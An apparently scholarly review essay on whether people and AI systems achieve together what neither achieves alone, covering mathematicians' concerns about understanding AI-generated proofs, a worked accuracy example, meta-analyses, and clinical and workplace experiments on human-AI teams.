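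These answers look inconsistent, because digesting proofs is a way of producing understanding. One explanation is that the respondents think real understanding comes from searching for a proof. One compared an AI's proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. Every plank is solid, but someone who crosses it never touches the rock of the valley and can't tell why the bridge had to be built there. Another doubted that anyone could become a real mathematician only by reading proofs. Others mentioned money, or doubted that universities would pay people to explain what machines had found.

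One respondent, by contrast, found it exciting to discover new results but had mostly wanted to learn the answers, and did not mind how. The respondent who used the bridge analogy conceded that no mathematician has ever rediscovered every proof. Before AI, however, one could usually find someone who had worked through the proof and ask them about it. Krenn and colleagues require a similar ability to explain from an agent of understanding, and an AI that could answer such questions would remove part of the complaint.

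Brandenberger and colleagues describe the survey as an informal temperature check. They distributed it through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, so people with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to answer. Nearly all the answers came in before OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 open problems on October 6, and well before the Riemann proof. The survey is good evidence that many young mathematicians are worried and care about understanding, but it can't show that mathematicians now understand less than they did.

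### Did mathematicians ever reward understanding?

Zibrowius (2026), in *Disgusted by AI?*, calls the talk of a lost community of shared understanding a "feel-good fairy-tale". He argues that mathematicians have always valued being the first to prove a theorem above everything else, and that the AI companies are following rules mathematicians made. Explaining a known proof well may earn applause, but proving something first gets people jobs and grants. He recalls a speaker who was privately pleased to have given an incomprehensible talk. He also describes an eminent mathematician who worked through the summer holidays to publish a construction from an AI model, for fear that someone else would ask the same question and get the same answer. He notes that even the Leiden Declaration lists among its values that specific authors take credit for their discoveries.

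In *Slow Maths*, Gallagher (2026), writing as head of the French Mathematical Society, also blames the profession for its prizes and its race to publish. Bessis unintentionally gives an example. After leaving academia, he announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk, and he never wrote down the proof. He had hoped that a younger mathematician would do it, but by claiming the result he had removed the incentive.

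Zibrowius is convincing about what mathematicians reward, but people don't always reward what they value. The declaration he quotes also says that mathematics produces understanding, clarity and judgment. Rewarding whoever proved a theorem first may have been a reasonable way to reward understanding when hardly anyone could prove a hard theorem without understanding a great deal. Committees that counted theorems were also roughly measuring understanding. AI breaks that connection, so the same rule now rewards something different.

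*Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) argues that mathematicians should give up their "ownership culture" and judge people more by talks, discussion and oral examinations. STOC's video requirement is a small step in that direction. An oral examination goes further and resembles the referee's role in Krenn and colleagues' test, so one could examine a person and an AI on the same proof and compare them.

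### Whose understanding is missing?

When people say that nobody understands a proof, they may mean that the AI doesn't understand it, that its human partners don't, or both. The AI's lack of understanding has different consequences for collaboration than the humans' does.

Human collaborators have sometimes lacked reflective justification. Srinivasa Ramanujan sent G. H. Hardy pages of formulas, many without proofs, and the two began one of the most famous collaborations in mathematics. Ramanujan often could not have met Hila's standard, but he had a remarkable sense of which formulas were worth trying, which is closer to understanding in de Regt and Dieks's sense. So an AI does not seem to need reflective knowledge to be a collaborator. It may need some grasp of what follows from what, because without it an AI could make suggestions but could hardly help decide what to try after one fails.

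When the human partner stops understanding the work, the human's own place in the collaboration is in doubt, however capable the AI is. The mathematician found the gap in the AI's proof because she could follow the argument. Otherwise, she could only have accepted or rejected the result, and the AI would have set the direction of the inquiry. A respondent to the survey described something similar after several professors sent over AI-generated proofs to check. The respondent found it insulting to go from being a collaborator to being a "machine checker".

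People can lose that place gradually. One respondent asked AI to explain arguments in papers step by step, and found that working things out alone got harder each time. Another got stuck less often, but had missed some obvious observations because the AI hadn't suggested them. It is hard to keep looking for ideas when there are already several to choose from.

The human doesn't have to understand everything at once. The mathematician could not have said beforehand why determinants would be relevant, but she understood why on a second reading, while she could still change the proof. The people now working through the Riemann archive started after the proof was finished, so they are studying a result more than collaborating on it. Another respondent pointed out that a model forgets whatever it understood as soon as it stops thinking. A new copy would have to start with the same 17 million lines,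 although it could read them much faster.

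## Do people and AI achieve together what neither achieves alone?

A person who no longer understands an AI's work may also have stopped improving it. Researchers can test this by comparing what the person does alone, what the AI does alone and what the two do together. They call the result complementarity, or synergy, if the pair does better than either member alone, and augmentation if the pair does better than the person alone but not the AI alone. Augmentation is much easier to achieve, since a person does better even with a calculator than without one.

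People can act together without performing any better, as Marta and José do when they walk to the bank no faster than either would alone. But complementarity, where a pair does better than either member would alone, matters to the idea that a person and an AI form a joint epistemic agent. List believes in group agents because positing them explains things that facts about their members don't. If a pair never did better than its stronger member, that member's ability would explain most of what the pair got right, and there would be little reason to posit a joint agent as well.

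### A hundred questions with two answers

Suppose a doctor and an AI each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions about scans. The doctor is right on 80 and the AI on 90. Their errors are independent, meaning that the AI is no more likely to fail on the questions she gets wrong than on the others. On average, the answers then divide like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 72 | 8 |
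| Doctor wrong | 18 | 2 |

The doctor and the AI agree on 74 questions, and their shared answer is right on 72 of those. They disagree on the other 26, and the AI is right on 18 of them. So the pair beats the AI alone only if the doctor sides with the right answer in more than 18 of the 26 disagreements. If she tossed a coin each time, she would get 13 right on average, for a total of 85, which is better than her own score of 80 but worse than the AI's 90. If she always chose correctly, the pair would score 98.

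If the doctor always deferred to the AI, the pair would score 90, so any gain has to come from overruling it. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi prove a general version of this in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026). When the AI is more accurate than the person and the pair always keeps an answer they agree on, the pair outperforms both members if and only if the person is right more often than wrong when overruling the AI. For example, if the doctor overrules it six times and is right five of those times, the pair scores 94.

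This is hard because she is right in only 8 of the 26 disagreements (31%). She has to pick out those 8, and being right on 80% of all questions doesn't show that she can.

Shared errors make it even harder for a person and an AI to do better together than either does alone. If the doctor also got wrong all ten of the questions the AI got wrong, she could never correct it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that this can happen in research because people and AI systems may rely on the same literature, data and conventional assumptions.

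### Two meta-analyses

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

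The result depended on the task. When people chose among fixed options, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, the pair did better (*g* = 0.19). Only 34 comparisons involved creating, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work has routine parts an AI can do while the person supplies the idea. In most decision tasks, though, the person and the AI each gave a complete answer and the person made the final choice, as in the example with the scans.

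Pairs also did better than either member alone when the person was the better of the two (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments with the same design, an AI was 73% accurate at both spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

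These results are now mainly of historical interest, because most of the systems were not generative AI. Even then, the pattern was not uniform. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023.

The same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI. For *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (*g* = −0.35). The loss shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments.

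Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons could show a loss or a gain of this kind, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The researchers also checked the agents' work on only 30 papers per stage. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so it presumably provides little evidence about the newest models. Still, stronger models seem unlikely to reverse the result for decisions, since a stronger AI leaves the person fewer mistakes to correct.

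Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This finding is exploratory, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

### Doctors who can overrule an AI

Medicine provides some of the best evidence because researchers can record a clinician's answer before and after seeing the AI's. Campagner and colleagues reanalyzed seven such studies. In three, the final answers were more accurate than both the clinicians' first answers and the AI's, and the clinicians' first answers had been slightly more accurate than the AI's. In the other four, the AI had been more accurate, and the clinicians were wrong more often than right when they overruled it.

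Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less likely to correct it. But their counts suggest that clinicians often held out in the wrong cases rather than deferring too much, perhaps because they had already committed themselves to an answer. In the four studies without a gain, clinicians stuck to their first answer in between 68% and 87% of disagreements. In one of these, a study of knee scans, 12 radiologists overruled the AI 440 times and were wrong in 238 of those cases. All four studies used simulated AI systems, so the pattern may differ with real ones.

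*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, a real system that answers questions about skin disease and cites medical texts. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions and could change their answers after seeing CORA's answers and citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but they did no better than CORA alone.

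The reason is much the same as in the example with the scans. In 219 cases, either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both. CORA was right in 171 of these, so the physicians needed more than 171 correct final answers to beat it, and they reached 141. They accepted CORA's correct answers about 64% of the time and kept their own correct answers about 65% of the time, so they relied on CORA too little in some cases and too much in others.

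Citations did not reliably help physicians choose. They gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported a wrong answer from CORA, but in only 2 of 25 when they saw no such support. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations experimentally, but the results suggest that evidence meant to help people check an AI can also make its mistakes more convincing.

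*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 70 clinicians worked with a version of GPT-4 designed for collaboration. It was supposed to assess each case independently, compare its assessment with the clinician's and comment on where they disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90% according to the paper's abstract and 87% according to its results section. Neither figure differs significantly from the clinicians' scores with AI, so the trial doesn't show that clinicians with AI did either better or worse than the AI alone.

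At least 95% of the clinicians in each group agreed that the tool gave them a valuable collaborative experience. That may well be true, but it is not evidence of complementarity. The transcripts suggest that the clinicians' answers influenced the AI's supposedly independent assessment, which would have made the two more likely to share errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews this trial and two earlier GPT-4 trials, and concludes that pairing a physician with even a strong model does not guarantee an improvement.

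### Mixed teams at work

Most real work can't be checked against known correct answers, and an AI can contribute more than a second opinion. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent based on GPT-4o. Each team had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, edit text, and choose or generate images in a shared workspace. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI, though nearly all of those with an AI guessed correctly.

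People with an AI partner made 50% more ads per person. Raters scored their text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale but their images slightly lower, and their ads resembled one another more. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where people saw them nearly five million times. Ads from the two kinds of team did about equally well in clicks, cost per click and the time people spent reading the report.

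The 50% is per worker, and a team of two people has twice as many workers, so it still made about a third more ads in total than one person with an AI. The agent therefore replaced part of a human colleague's work, as Ju and Aral also conclude.

Pairs of people who exchanged more friendly and personal messages were more productive, but people working with the agent did better when they kept to the task. They also left more of the writing to the agent. These are correlations, but they suggest that working productively with an AI may be more like giving instructions than like teamwork.

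*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared as a working paper in 2025, reports another large experiment, at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. For one day, 791 employees worked on real product problems from their own business units, either alone or in pairs of one commercial specialist and one from research and development. About half of each group could use a system built on GPT-4. Experts who did not know who had produced each solution then rated its quality.

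| Who worked on the problem | Quality compared with one person without AI, in standard deviations | Share of solutions in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people without AI | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

On average, one person with AI did at least as well as two people without it, and adding a second person to the AI made almost no difference. The second person may have mattered more for exceptional solutions, but the difference between 7.7% and 15% was not quite statistically significant. Solutions made with AI were more than twice as long, which may have impressed the raters.

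AI also took over some of what a colleague from another department usually provides. Technical and commercial employees working alone without AI tended to propose ideas from their own side of the business, while those working with it proposed similar mixtures of both. This suggests complementarity, though the experiment can't rule out that the AI alone would have produced the same mixture.

An earlier study suggests a larger role for human colleagues. Li, Zhou and Mikel-Hong (2024), in *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams*, compared 122 teams, some of which had GPT-4, with 139 individuals who each had it. Teams with AI did best, and giving every member a separate AI did not improve the teams' average performance. Individuals with AI matched the teams without it only when they spent about as long on the task.

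None of these three experiments tested an AI working alone. They show that an AI can do some of what a human teammate does, but they can't show that the person working with it adds anything to the AI's work. That comparison would have been worth making at Procter & Gamble, where many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in their final text. Someone would still have had to write the AI's instructions, but the researchers could have written one standard prompt for every problem.

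### When the AI outgrows its partner

Suppose the AI in the example improves to 99% accuracy while the doctor stays at 80%. Out of 1,000 questions, they would disagree on about 206, and she would be right on 8 of those. Even if she always knew when to overrule the AI, the pair's score would rise only from 99% to 99.8%. Someone in her position could become the AI's supervisor, its audience or the person who decides what it works on.

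A supervisor can be useful without being better than the AI at the task, because some failures take little expertise to notice. For example, a doctor might see that the AI has analyzed another patient's scan. But people are poor at watching for rare mistakes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when they received wrong suggestions presented as an AI's. In another, recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with an AI that researchers had deliberately made imperfect.

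Supervision works better when checking work is much easier than doing it, but in those cases a program such as Lean may do most of the checking. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* argues that people and AI systems should have authority according to their demonstrated competence, and that keeping a human in the loop "ceremonially" is not enough. This seems right for individual decisions but is harder to apply to accountability, since someone may have to answer for a decision she was not competent to improve.

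People who read an AI's finished proof to understand it are closer to an audience than to contributors. If they find a simpler argument or a new application, they have started another inquiry and are contributors to it.

Choosing the questions is the most promising role for a person. Someone who notices that a hospital has been asking the wrong question about its scans could improve its decisions more than someone who correctly overrules the AI eight times in a thousand. The meta-analyses can't measure this contribution because in every experiment they include, the researchers had already chosen the task. Vaccaro and colleagues also note that their 2024 analysis leaves out tasks that a person or an AI can't do at all without the other.

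However, people may choose less well after an AI has done the thinking beforehand. Participants at Procter & Gamble came up with five ideas and then picked one to develop. Teams without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for participants with AI. Those with AI still ended up with better ideas, because all five were better to start with. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the AI's feedback may have been too positive, or that people had thought less deeply about ideas they developed with its help.

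AI systems can also propose questions, and they may become better at predicting which ones will be productive. People would still have a reason to choose, because a question can matter to them even if it is not the most productive one. A patient may want to know whether she will be able to play the violin after an operation, even if a medical researcher or an AI would choose a different question. This is a reason for people to keep control over the aims of an inquiry, but it doesn't show that they make its results more accurate.

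### Better results without joint knowledge

Two teachers who each mark half of a pile of exams finish sooner than either would alone, but that doesn't mean they know anything together. Much of the gain from working with AI may come from dividing work in this way. A hospital could even get better diagnoses than doctors or the AI would give alone by following a simple rule, such as using the AI's diagnosis except on one type of scan that doctors read better. The rule would work even if neither the doctor nor the AI had access to the other's answers.

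One comparison is a ship's navigation team, an example from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins that Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues (2026) discuss in *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems*. Crew members read different instruments and mark a chart to work out together where the ship is. On Hutchins's account, the knowledge of its position belongs to the whole system of people, charts and instruments. The crew also divide the labor, but they combine their results into one claim about the ship's position, which they use to steer and can correct when a new reading conflicts with it. A person and an AI would need something similar before it made sense to say they knew a result together, and a higher score doesn't show that they have it.

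A pair might also have joint knowledge without complementarity. Two navigators could work out a ship's position together even if either could have done it alone. So complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for joint knowledge, though it is good evidence that both members contributed something useful.

The person may even come to know less as the pair's results improve. Kuhn and colleagues describe a graduate student who has a language model draft the argument of a review article, polishes it, and then struggles to defend it. The example is invented, but a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues, cited in Li and Zheng's *Generativism* (2026), found a similar effect among nearly 1,000 high school students. Those who practiced mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 interface did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without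 AI. A version with safeguards for learning removed the harm but gave no lasting advantage.

How people use the AI seems to matter. Kuhn and colleagues report trials by Liu and colleagues in which 61% of participants with AI mainly asked it for solutions, and later did worse on their own than they had at the start. The 27% who mainly asked for hints and clarification improved. The two groups started out equally able, but participants chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in motivation.

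The mathematician used the AI more like the second group did, since she checked its proof herself. The AI clearly helped her, but she may not have helped the AI. The proof checker would have rejected the faulty proof anyway, and the AI might have repaired it without her. She could test this by giving several fresh copies of the AI her theorem and the proof checker, and leaving them to run overnight. If most of them proved the theorem, the AI could have achieved alone what the pair achieved, although she would still know why determinants were relevant.
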